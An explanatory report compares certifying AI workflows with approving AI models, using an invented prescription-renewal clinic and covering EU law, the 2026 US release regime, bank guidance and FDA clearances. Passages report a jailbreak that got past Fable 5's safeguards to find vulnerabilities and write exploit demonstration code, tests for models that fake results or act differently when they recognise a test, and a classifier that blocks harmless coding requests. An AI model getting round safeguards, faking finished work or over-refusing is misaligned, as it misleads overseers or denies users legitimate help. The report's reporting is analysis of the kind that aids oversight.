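# Certifying AI Workflows Instead of AI Models

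## Approving a model and approving a workflow

Workflow certification is a way of approving artificial intelligence (AI) for one defined task. A regulator, auditor or employer examines the task, together with the software, rules and people that carry it out, and records a decision that the task may run under stated conditions. The alternative is to examine the AI component by itself and approve it for general use. The European Union's AI Act does some of each, placing duties on the makers of general-purpose models and on the makers of systems that contain them.

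The choice between approving a model and approving a workflow matters because the parts of an AI product change at different speeds. A clinic may keep the same procedure for renewing prescriptions for years, while its language model supplier releases several new versions and the clinic takes on new kinds of patients. A certificate issued in January may then describe a combination of software and patients that no longer exists in June. The main question about approving workflows is whether such a certificate is still valid.

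### An invented clinic

A hypothetical clinic automates its handling of prescription renewal requests, a task similar to one that Utah has tested in staged pilots. A patient writes through the clinic's website that she is nearly out of lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, and asks for three more months' supply. A language model reads her message and fills in a form with the drug, the dose and anything she mentions about her health. Ordinary code then fetches her record and checks whether the drug is on her current list, whether the dose matches, and whether her last kidney test is recent enough. Finally, the model reads her latest clinic notes for anything those checks would miss.

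The process can end in three ways. The software renews the prescription at the same dose, refuses and tells the patient why, or escalates the case to a clinician. It cannot start a new drug or change a dose. Suppose the patient adds that she has had a dry cough since spring. That is a known side effect of lisinopril, so the software should escalate, even though every check in the code passes.

### Model, workflow and intended use

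A model is the trained AI component, such as a large language model, that people can use for many purposes. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found 43 definitions for "model" and related terms and 83 for "system". They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, while a system adds other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

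A workflow is a defined task pipeline, made up of inputs, steps, model calls, tools, permitted actions, checks and the points where work is handed over to people. It is narrower than a system because it has a particular task, which a system such as a chatbot may not have. But it is wider in that it includes people, such as a clinician who receives escalated cases.

Where the line between model and workflow falls can decide who is held responsible for a failure. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese court that convicted the developers of an application, AlienChat, for producing obscene material. The court faulted the developers rather than the underlying model because components they had added led the model to produce it. Specialists do not always draw this line clearly either. Google DeepMind had published a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough.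 *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its memory, tools and guardrails.

Intended use is the purpose, users, cases and setting for which an authority approves a system. The AI Act's near equivalent, "intended purpose", includes "the specific context and conditions of use" (European Commission, *Article 3*). For the clinic, the intended use might be repeat prescriptions for registered adults who write in English through the website.

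Two kinds of change can make what runs differ from what an authority tested. A model upgrade, by either the operator or the supplier, replaces or retrains the model inside a workflow. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to test a system and the cases it handles in use. For example, if the clinic takes over the care of a nursing home, its software will start handling patients who take ten drugs at once, even though its code hasn't changed.

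### Fixed pipelines and agents

How hard a workflow is to certify depends a good deal on whether its steps are fixed in advance or chosen by a model. In Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (December 2024), Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang drew the usual distinction between two kinds of system. In a "workflow", language models and tools run along "predefined code paths". In an "agent", the model directs its own process and decides which tools to use. Because a defined workflow can also contain an agent, "fixed pipeline" is a safer term for the first kind.

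The clinic as described is a fixed pipeline in which the code always reads, fetches, checks and decides in the same order, and the model fills in text at two points. To build it as an agent, a developer would give the model a goal ("deal with this request") and tools for searching records, writing prescriptions and messaging patients. The model would then choose a tool, look at the result and choose again until it judged the job done. Anthropic recommends agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps, and warns that they cost more and that their errors can compound. Fixed pipelines offer predictability on well-defined tasks. The law does not distinguish between the two designs. The European Commission notes that "AI agent" has no legal definition, and that the AI Act's definitions of systems and general-purpose models cover agents.

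In the fixed version, a tester can write made-up records that exercise every branch of the code, and sample only at the two places where the model's output can vary. In the agent version, the sequence of steps varies too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that agents able to solve a task often fail to do so consistently. Across repeated runs, they picked similar types of action but varied the order. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) concludes that one success proves little and that testers have to run each task several times. If each run succeeded independently with probability 0.9, eight runs would all succeed only 43% of the time.

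Fixed steps do not make a workflow correct, though. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) points out that deterministic execution makes the rules testable but cannot guarantee that the model selected the right operation. Suppose a patient takes both hydralazine and hydroxyzine, which have easily confused names, and asks to renew one of them. If the model records the other, the code will find it on her list, the request will pass every check, and the workflow will renew a drug she did not ask for.

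Several designs fall between the two kinds. In *GraphFlow* (2026), an agent picks an approved workflow diagram and supplies the parameters, and unpredictable steps are allowed only at marked points in the diagram. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) describes a fixed workflow with one added agent task that an operator can remove without breaking the rest. The agent may propose claims and tests but never grants approval, and the demonstration version stops it after 300 seconds or 16 tool calls. A clinic could similarly use an agent to search old notes and leave the renewal decision to the code.

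### What the clinic would learn from each approval

Suppose an authority had approved the clinic's language model for general use. The clinic would know that the model had done well on broad tests, perhaps of medical knowledge and resistance to harmful requests, but not whether the model notices a cough that a patient mentions in passing, whether the code fetches the right person's record, or whether anyone reads the escalated cases before the weekend. The same approval would apply to a law firm using the model to summarise contracts.

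A workflow approval would be much more specific. It might state that this pipeline, with this version of the model and these prompts, may renew prescriptions for drugs on a given list for registered adults, and must escalate any new symptom. It might also record how often the pipeline's decisions matched those of a panel of pharmacists on a test sample. This approval would be no use to the law firm, and would not even cover the same clinic using the same model to draft referral letters.

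The argument for assessing how a model is used is that safety depends on information the model doesn't have. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, give the example of phishing. The phishing email itself is ordinary, and the malicious part is the page it links to, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Participants at a US research workshop agreed that harm depends on context. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) gives the example of a robot that spills water, which matters less in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs care.

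Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mainly about misuse, and they say their argument applies less strongly to other failures. The clinic's main worry is honest error, so a small case from Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, is more relevant. They tested an agent that screened a Vietnamese bank's new customers against a United Nations sanctions list, running it in shadow mode so that its output had no effect. The agent missed two matches because a misconfigured rule stripped the accents from Vietnamese names. A test of the language model alone would have been unlikely to find that error.

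Model-level work still has a role. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the phishing argument, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting, and that blanket rules in either direction are unhelpful. This seems right, because if a model readily obeys instructions hidden in a patient's message, every workflow that uses the model inherits the weakness, and it would be wasteful for each clinic to discover it separately.

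### Validation, certification, authorisation and endorsement

People use "approved" for four different acts, and a product can have any one of them without the others.

Under ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for this vocabulary, validation applies to "a specific intended use or application" and requires objective evidence that the product meets stated requirements. The clinic can validate the software itself by running several hundred old requests through it and comparing the results with what its pharmacists decided.

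Certification is a statement by a third party that the requirements have been met. The third party must be independent of the provider and have no interest as a user. If the software company signs the statement itself, the standard calls it a "declaration". ISO/IEC adds that certification gives an assurance but is not by itself a legal guarantee, and that the issuer can suspend or withdraw it. The term "workflow certificate" is looser and means a recorded decision by a regulator, auditor or employer that one workflow may run under stated conditions. An employer's certificate would not meet the standard's requirement of independence.

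Authorisation is permission to operate, and it comes from whoever has the power to forbid operation. Tuan and Sanyal keep it separate from the test result in their design for a "Trust Certificate". An agent that passes at least 95% of its test scenarios is "approved", one that passes between 80% and 95% is "conditional", and anything lower is "rejected". A separate gate then acts on the verdict, and a human with the right authority must decide conditional cases. A workflow with an excellent certificate may still lack authorisation, for example where the law allows only people to prescribe medicines. A regulator may also authorise a pilot in order to gather evidence that does not exist yet.

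An endorsement is a public recommendation. A pharmacists' society might tell its members that the clinic's software is worth using. The society may have studied the software carefully or seen it demonstrated at a conference, but in either case its endorsement does not authorize anyone to use it.

### The attraction and the doubt

The attraction of approving a workflow is that the claim can be tested, because it specifies a population and a pass mark, which "safe for general use" does not. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability as R = E[u(x)], where x is a case drawn from the population D that the workflow serves, and u(x) is 1 if the AI and its human reviewers together handle the case correctly and 0 if they do not. Testers use one set of cases to set a rule for when the AI escalates to a human, then freeze the rule and try it on a second set. The workflow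 qualifies only if the lower confidence bound on R clears the target. The study applied this method to 750 questions about patient records, using half to set the rule and half to test it. Two models that were right 72.8% and 72.5% of the time when working alone needed human review of 39.2% and 29.6% of cases to qualify at a target of 76%. The models were nearly tied on accuracy, but a hospital using the first would have to pay for human review of about a third more cases. These figures assume that reviewers get 90% of their cases right, which the study did not measure, and a 76% target would be far too low for prescriptions.

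The system that was tested may not be the one that runs next month. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) warns that suppliers may change cloud models without notice, even when the models have version numbers. It advises pinning the version and replaying recorded cases at every update. The model is also only one of the things that shape behaviour; *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists prompts, retrieved documents, tools and users' habits among the others. Designers of certificates have mostly responded by making them easy to invalidate. Tuan and Sanyal would bind theirs to the exact code, model version and formal rulebook, so that any change voids it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose certificates that need renewal whenever an agent's specifications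 or surroundings change, with a quicker route for minor updates. Chatrath and colleagues would rerun the agent after any material change to it or to the population it serves. These rules keep approval tied to what was tested, but they could be expensive. A clinic whose supplier updates often would have to keep retesting or stay on an ageing model for as long as the supplier keeps it available. A looser rule would leave the certificate attached to software that nobody had tested. A signature over version numbers also would not address the nursing home case, because new patients do not change any version number.

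An upgrade and a shift affect different terms in the formula for R. An upgrade changes u, the way the workflow handles a given case, so the clinic needs to know how much of the old evidence still applies to the new model and how much retesting would restore the claim. A shift changes D, the cases themselves. The clinic then needs a way to find out that its patients no longer resemble the test sample, and it needs to know how far they can drift before the certificate stops applying to them.

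## What approval of a whole model can establish

Developers usually test new language models before releasing them, and governments have begun to do the same. A clinic that buys access to a model benefits from this testing at no extra cost, and it needs to know how much of the testing applies to a job such as renewing prescriptions.

### What testers examine

Tests for dangerous capabilities measure what a model could do for someone who means harm. In cybersecurity, testers typically give the model software with known flaws and a goal, such as taking control of a server, and record how far it gets. In biology, they may compare people who have the model with people who have only the internet. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor credit an OpenAI study of this kind for using the internet as a baseline, but add that it did not measure whether AI helps anyone get the laboratory,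 reagents and equipment that a would-be bioterrorist also needs.

Testers also attack the model with jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around its safeguards, often by wording a request in an unusual way. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak unlocks something the safeguards block only as a precaution, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific harmful behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a class of harmful behaviours. Anthropic is drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a jailbreak's breadth, how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how much effort an attack needs, and how easily others could obtain the technique.

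Models may show some tendencies across many tasks, such as inventing facts, agreeing too readily with the user, or claiming to have finished work they have not done. Testers look for these habits in staged situations. They might give a model a programming task that has no honest solution and see whether it says so or fakes a result. But a model that recognises a staged situation may behave differently in a real one.

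Finally, testers examine the developer's safeguards, many of which sit outside the trained model. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two products built on the same model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 was for general use and came with strong classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block potentially dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic considered the model fit for general use only with Fable 5's stronger safeguards.

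### What the results prove

A capability test can prove that a model can do something. Failing the test is much weaker evidence that the model cannot do it, because a better prompt, better tools or more attempts might have revealed the ability.

Attack tests have a similar limit. If 300 randomly chosen attempts all fail, testers can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 100 such attempts would succeed. But attackers look for whatever the testers overlooked instead of choosing at random, and they can keep trying. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

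None of these results measures how often the clinic's software will make a mistake. The reliability formula R = E[u(x)] covers the clinic's own cases and the whole pipeline, while a general test uses other cases and leaves out most of the workflow.

An invented benchmark of 1,000 medical questions has 900 about simple cases and 100 about patients who take several drugs. A model that answers 95% of the simple questions and 65% of the harder ones correctly scores 92% overall. If 40% of the clinic's patients take several drugs, the same model will be right only 83% of the time there. The share of requests with an uncaught mistake also depends on the rest of the pipeline. If the code caught half of the model's mistakes and sent those cases to a clinician, that share would fall from 17% to 8.5%.

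The clinic can still use model-level results to rule models out. A model that often reports skipped work as done is a poor candidate for almost any pipeline, and the clinic can reject it before spending money on testing it. The clinic still has to run its own tests on models with good results.

### Two sets of duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act has one set of duties for general-purpose models and another for high-risk systems. Makers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations carries "systemic risk". Makers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, test them under attack, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policymakers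 have no meaningful basis for choosing thresholds like this.

The duties on models have applied since August 2, 2025, but no EU authority has to approve a model before its release.

The duties that apply to a system depend largely on its intended purpose. A tool that uses a language model to rank job applicants is a high-risk system, so the company that sells it must manage the risks, keep logs, provide for human oversight and make the tool accurate enough for its purpose. The company must also complete a conformity assessment before the sale, and another if it later modifies the tool substantially. None of these duties apply if the same model runs inside a recipe app. Most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems may carry out the assessment themselves, and the result is then called a declaration, not a certification, in ISO/IEC's vocabulary.

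The duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them and took effect on July 27, 2026, according to *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, by the law firm Cooley. That was six days before many of the duties were due to start. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

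The amendments postponed only certain duties and kept the Act's general application date of August 2, 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that they also gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. So for now the duties on models apply, while the part of the Act that most resembles workflow approval does not yet apply.

### The US release regime of 2026

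The US arrangements grew out of worries about hacking. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs agencies to develop a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

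The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. By its terms, nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

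On June 12, ten days after the order, the government imposed mandatory export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic says the cause was a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Many less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

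On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1.

Anyone who had built a workflow on Fable 5 went almost three weeks without it and needed to check it again once access was restored. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A company that uses Fable 5 to review code could therefore get some answers from a model it had never tested for that job.

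Whether the United States now licenses AI models is in dispute. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that it does. It points to OpenAI, which launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview on June 26 at the government's request and, according to Axios, received a "green light" for a broad launch in July. It also cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted. But *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official told CNBC the government does not approve private companies' AI releases.

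The framework's text might answer the question, but the government kept it private after finalising it in August, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covers.

Critics of the June 12 decision object to how the government made it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it arbitrary because it was not based on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold for danger. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog describes export law as a strained fit. A Biden-era rule would have created an export category for model weights (the trained parameters), but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

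The lack of a public standard limits what anyone can conclude from Fable 5's return. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. That is some evidence about the risk of hacking, but not about how well Fable 5 reads a patient's message, which the dispute was never about.

### Banks and their models

Bank regulators have issued guidance on models for much longer, though they use the word more narrowly. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), defines a model as a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into "quantitative estimates". A credit score is a typical example. The new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2, replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, as American Banker's *Regulators'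 guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* explains.

To validate such a model, a bank checks that the reasoning behind it is sound and compares its estimates with actual outcomes. If a model predicts that 3% of a group of borrowers will default, the bank can wait and count the defaults. This method works because the model has a defined task. The OCC also warns that practices suited to one bank may not suit another that uses a model for a different purpose. This kind of validation is closer in spirit to approving a workflow than to approving a language model for general use.

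The new guidance excludes deterministic, rule-based software, as well as generative and agentic AI, which the OCC calls "novel and rapidly evolving". If a bank copied the clinic's design and put fixed code around a language model, the guidance would cover neither the code nor the model. Under a footnote, banks should let their own risk management guide the controls on anything outside the guidance's scope, according to *SR 26-2 lands*, a blog post by the vendor Roval AI. Even where the guidance applies, it is only advice, and the OCC says it will not criticise a bank for departing from it.

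In April the agencies said that they planned to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". Anyone who writes rules for these tools will face a practical difficulty because the same language model might summarise complaints and draft loan letters, and it produces no single estimate that a bank could compare with actual outcomes. The bank would have to define each task and measure the model's performance on it separately.

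### Whether safety belongs to the model

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions to their claim that safety is not a property of the model, but they apply it well beyond phishing, including to disinformation. Even if a model refused every request to write something false, a propagandist could ask it for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context himself. They cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false ones.

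They would therefore place most defences where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of malicious websites already protect against phishing this way, whether a person or a model wrote the email. They also want the companies that host models to monitor accounts for misuse, since hundreds of requests reveal more about a person's intentions than one. In a longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they again argue that the main defences against misuse belong downstream of the model.

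Their exceptions include sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to produce because they are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also consider attack tests useful as an early warning of what criminals will soon be able to do. They would rather have outsiders run these tests, because a developer has little reason to look very hard. If it discovers that its model is good at hacking, it may have no way to prevent that use, and would then have to admit to releasing the model anyway.

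Advocates of regulating the most capable models worry that downstream defences may not be ready in time. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons for regulating the models themselves: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a deployed model, and capabilities spread. They proposed risk assessments before release and scrutiny by outside experts, and discussed licensing as one way to enforce such standards.

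Both camps agree that no developer can make a model refuse every harmful use. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that society should build its defences outside the model, while Anderljung and colleagues conclude that someone should check the model before it is released. Much of their disagreement is about whether defenders can adapt as fast as models improve.

Events in 2026 supported both views. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor could cite an analysis they had worked on, which found that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection. Two years later, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. That strengthens the case for testing such models before release. But the safeguards on Fable 5 run into the problem Narayanan and Kapoor described. A request to find the flaws in a program can look the same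 whether it comes from the program's owner or from a thief, so Anthropic blocks both, and honest programmers lose a useful tool.

The dispute is mainly about deliberate misuse, so it matters less to the clinic, whose main worry is accidental errors. But people who intend to misuse a model won't apply to have their workflows certified, so some checks have to be done on the model itself.

### Approving the developer

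Another option is to approve the company that makes the software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explored this for medical software from 2017 to 2022, in a pilot called Pre-Cert. The FDA hoped to shorten its review of each product if the company could show that it developed its products carefully and kept monitoring them after sale. *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the FDA's report on the pilot, describes how FDA staff appraised participating companies in person and remotely. The staff also identified 250 possible measures of performance, in categories such as complaints, defects and rollbacks (withdrawing an update and returning to the previous version).

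Only nine companies took part, because collecting the same information from ten or more would have required special clearance under US law. Few devices were eligible, and the FDA could not make participants supply more information than the law already required. It also began the appraisals without fixed criteria, to avoid constraining the design too early, and the results were not specific enough to support regulatory decisions.

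The FDA concluded that the approach was not practical under its existing legal powers and that a new approach would need legislation. It also found that, even with new legislation, a good appraisal of the company could not replace reviews of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. The FDA still thought an appraisal could save work, since a company's development process may be much the same across products. Reviewers could examine that process once and spend the rest of their time on what was particular to each device.

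## Defining the workflow to be certified

When the FDA reviews a single device, it starts from the manufacturer's written statement of what the device is for, and the rest of the review, including the tests, depends on that statement. A clinic that wants a certificate for its prescription software needs a similar statement, precise enough for a tester to tell whether it covers a given case.

### Intended use and risk

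In device regulation, a product's intended use is its general purpose, and its indications for use name the condition it addresses and the patients it is meant for. The intended use helps determine whether software is a medical device. In November 2025, an FDA advisory committee met to discuss mental-health products that use generative AI. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting* (2025) records that the chair limited the discussion to products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent mental-health conditions. This excluded general chatbots, although many people confide in them.

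The indications also limit what the FDA's permission covers. Most AI devices in the United States reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the FDA decides whether a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc's insulin app only for the indications listed in an enclosure to the clearance letter. UpDoc must apply again before making a major change to the intended use, or any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless the FDA has agreed to the change in advance.

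How closely software is examined depends on the harm its failure could cause. IEC 62304, the international standard for developing and maintaining medical-device software, has three safety classes. Class C is for software whose failure could cause death or serious injury, class B for lesser injuries, and class A for software that poses no unacceptable risk. Higher classes require more design and testing records. The clinic's software would probably be class C, because the wrong blood-pressure drug can put someone in hospital. Having a pharmacist check every renewal might lower the class, since the standard takes account of safeguards outside the software. A tool that used the same language model to book appointments might only be class A.

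The FDA suggested grading generative AI in much the same way in an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it describes as neither guidance nor a change of policy. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, reports that the FDA's paper scores each function on a grid by how independently it acts and how bad a wrong output would be. Advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low, while advice on adjusting insulin ranks high. Software that prescribes antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep throat ranks below software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA has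 not explained how this grid relates to the three existing legal classes of device, or how much evidence each part of it would require.

### Software of unknown provenance

Medical device makers rarely write all their own software. They buy databases and operating systems or download free code libraries, and often cannot see how the suppliers developed them. IEC 62304 calls such a component "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. The term covers generally available software not developed for use in a medical device, as well as older software without adequate development records.

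The standard lets a manufacturer use SOUP, with obligations that depend on the safety class. For the higher classes, the manufacturer writes down what the component must do, how well it must perform, and what hardware and software it needs to run. The manufacturer also records the component's name, supplier and exact version, works out how a failure could contribute to harm, checks the supplier's published list for relevant known bugs, and adds protection where necessary. When the component changes, the manufacturer repeats the analysis.

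A language model that the clinic reaches over the internet fits this description well. Its supplier built it for general use, and the clinic can't inspect the development records. The clinic can still set requirements for the model, such as copying every symptom in a patient's message onto the form. It can also trace the effects of a failure. If the model leaves out the cough, the code doesn't stop the process, and the patient gets three more months of a drug that is making her ill.

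The comparison with a database fails when the clinic has to decide what counts as a bug. A database's documentation specifies what a query should return, so anyone can recognise a wrong answer. No supplier specifies how its model will interpret "I've been hacking away since spring". If the model doesn't recognise this as a cough, it has not violated any specification, and the failure won't appear on a list of known bugs. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) describes the same problem in the FDA's terms: generative tools may accept open-ended inputs and give different outputs to similar prompts. The clinic can only estimate how often the model meets the requirement, by testing it on many messages.

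A hosted model also differs from an ordinary code library in who controls updates. The manufacturer's copy of a library stays the same until the manufacturer updates it, but a hosted model runs on the supplier's computers, where the supplier can change it. Covington reports that the FDA has asked for comments on how manufacturers could detect and respond to such changes, possibly through contracts and technical controls. A clinic could avoid this problem by downloading a model and running it on its own machines, but it still would not have a full specification.

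The FDA's discussion paper also raises the idea of a voluntary "master file", in which a model's developer would give the FDA confidential information for device makers to cite. Innolitics lists the suggested contents, which include the origin of the training data, known failures in healthcare and commitments to give notice of updates. The file would cover some of the information that device makers cannot see. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), it would not count as approval of the model for any medical use, and device makers would still have to show that their own products were safe and effective. The FDA acknowledges that model developers may have little incentive to disclose this information.

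### What the FDA has cleared

On January 7, 2026, the FDA cleared software from Aidoc that looks for urgent problems in CT scans (FDA, 2026). According to its indications for use, the AI system is "foundation model-based." A foundation model is a large, broadly trained model that developers can adapt to many tasks, and Aidoc adapted one and then locked it. The indications cover scans of the chest, abdomen or pelvis in patients aged 18 and over, and list 11 findings, including appendicitis and pelvic fracture. The software may flag a scan for earlier attention, but it cannot remove a scan from the queue or move it down, and a clinician must still look at the full images.

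Because the findings are on a list, Aidoc could test them one at a time, whereas no comparable test exists for a claim such as "reads CT scans well". For pelvic fracture, it used 280 cases from six US sites, according to Innolitics' *BriefCase-Triage*, a copy of the FDA's record. The software flagged 96.5% of the scans with a fracture and correctly left 96.4% of the others unflagged, both above the 80% pass mark.

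UpDoc's app, which the FDA cleared on December 23, 2025, is closer to the clinic's software. It is for adults with type 2 diabetes, and its labelling excludes type 1. A clinician sets a treatment plan, the patient reports blood sugar and symptoms by voice, chat or keypad, and the software uses the plan to calculate the next insulin dose. Unless the clinician chooses otherwise, no adjustment can exceed 20%. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't mention, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* says the documentation was consistent with a "major level of concern" because of the harm wrong insulin doses could do. UpDoc supplied software, cybersecurity and usability tests but did no clinical testing.

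It is unclear whether the December clearance was the first for a device with a language model. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026) reports that on June 25, 2026, UpDoc announced FDA clearance for what the company called the first medical software to use patient-facing large language models. The FDA's two public summaries of the December clearance describe a conversational agent but do not mention a language model. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) noted in June that the announcement might refer to a later clearance, although by August the firm was citing the December one as an example of a language-model device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* says the FDA does not appear to have authorised any generative AI device.

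If UpDoc does use a language model to talk to patients, its design resembles the clinic's, in which a model gathers facts and fixed code acts on them. Innolitics argues that the main danger in such a product is that the model will extract the wrong facts, since it cannot invent a dose. Testing for this is much easier than testing the quality of a machine's medical judgement.

The FDA's advisers had discussed these problems in November 2024. Aldo Badano, an FDA scientist, told them that open-ended inputs and outputs make a product's intended use hard to define, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting* (2024) records a reply from one speaker, Noah Zimmerman, that either unbounded outputs or a narrower focus could work for generative products, depending on the intended use.

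The committee's advice was more specific and resembles a table of contents for a workflow specification. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2024) says manufacturers should describe the use cases, the care setting, the expertise users need and whether a person reviews the output. They should also describe the limits on inputs and outputs, the known ways the device can fail, and whether the model is locked. The 2026 discussion paper keeps to this approach. The FDA would evaluate "the final user-facing device, as configured and intended to be deployed" (quoted by Innolitics), not the foundation model alone.

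### A specification for the clinic

The clinic's specification could fit on a page or two. The numbers here are invented, and a real clinic's pharmacists would need to choose their own.

| Item | What the specification states |
|---|---|
| Accepted inputs | A message in English, sent through the website by a registered patient aged 18 or over who has logged in, asking to renew a drug on the clinic's list of 40 |
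| Excluded cases | Patients whose records show a pregnancy, more than eight regular drugs, or a hospital stay in the past 30 days; requests on behalf of someone else |
| Allowed actions | Renew at the current dose for up to three months; refuse, with a reason from a fixed list; escalate to a clinician |
| Tool permissions | The model has no tools. The code can read the patient's drug list, test results and notes, add a renewal to the pharmacy queue, and send preset messages |
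| Escalation triggers | Any excluded case; a new symptom or a pregnancy in the message; a drug name on the form that is not in the message; a mismatch with the record; an overdue kidney test; a concern in the notes; a missing or garbled reply from the model |
| Log | The message, the completed form, the records fetched, the result of each check, the outcome, the time, and the number of the configuration record |
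| Responsible person | The lead pharmacist or a named deputy, who can stop the workflow at any time and makes sure that a clinician answers escalated requests within one working day |
| Configuration record | The exact versions and settings that the clinic tested |

Wherever possible, the exclusions use facts that ordinary code can check. Code can count the drugs in a record and send the case to a clinician before the model processes it. The limit of eight would therefore catch the nursing-home residents who take ten drugs as soon as the clinic began looking after them, but not a frail resident who takes six.

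Pregnancy appears twice in the table because lisinopril can harm a fetus and a patient may mention a pregnancy before it is in her record. The second check needs its own test because it depends on the model detecting the pregnancy from what she wrote.

The drug-name rule guards against mix-ups like the one between hydralazine and hydroxyzine, because the code escalates when it doesn't find the wrong name in the patient's message. It also escalates when the patient misspells the name or asks for "my blood pressure tablets", which is safe but creates work.

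No one can list every strange message in advance, so UpDoc's lock stops at any symptom outside the plan. The clinic can do the same by renewing only when every check passes.

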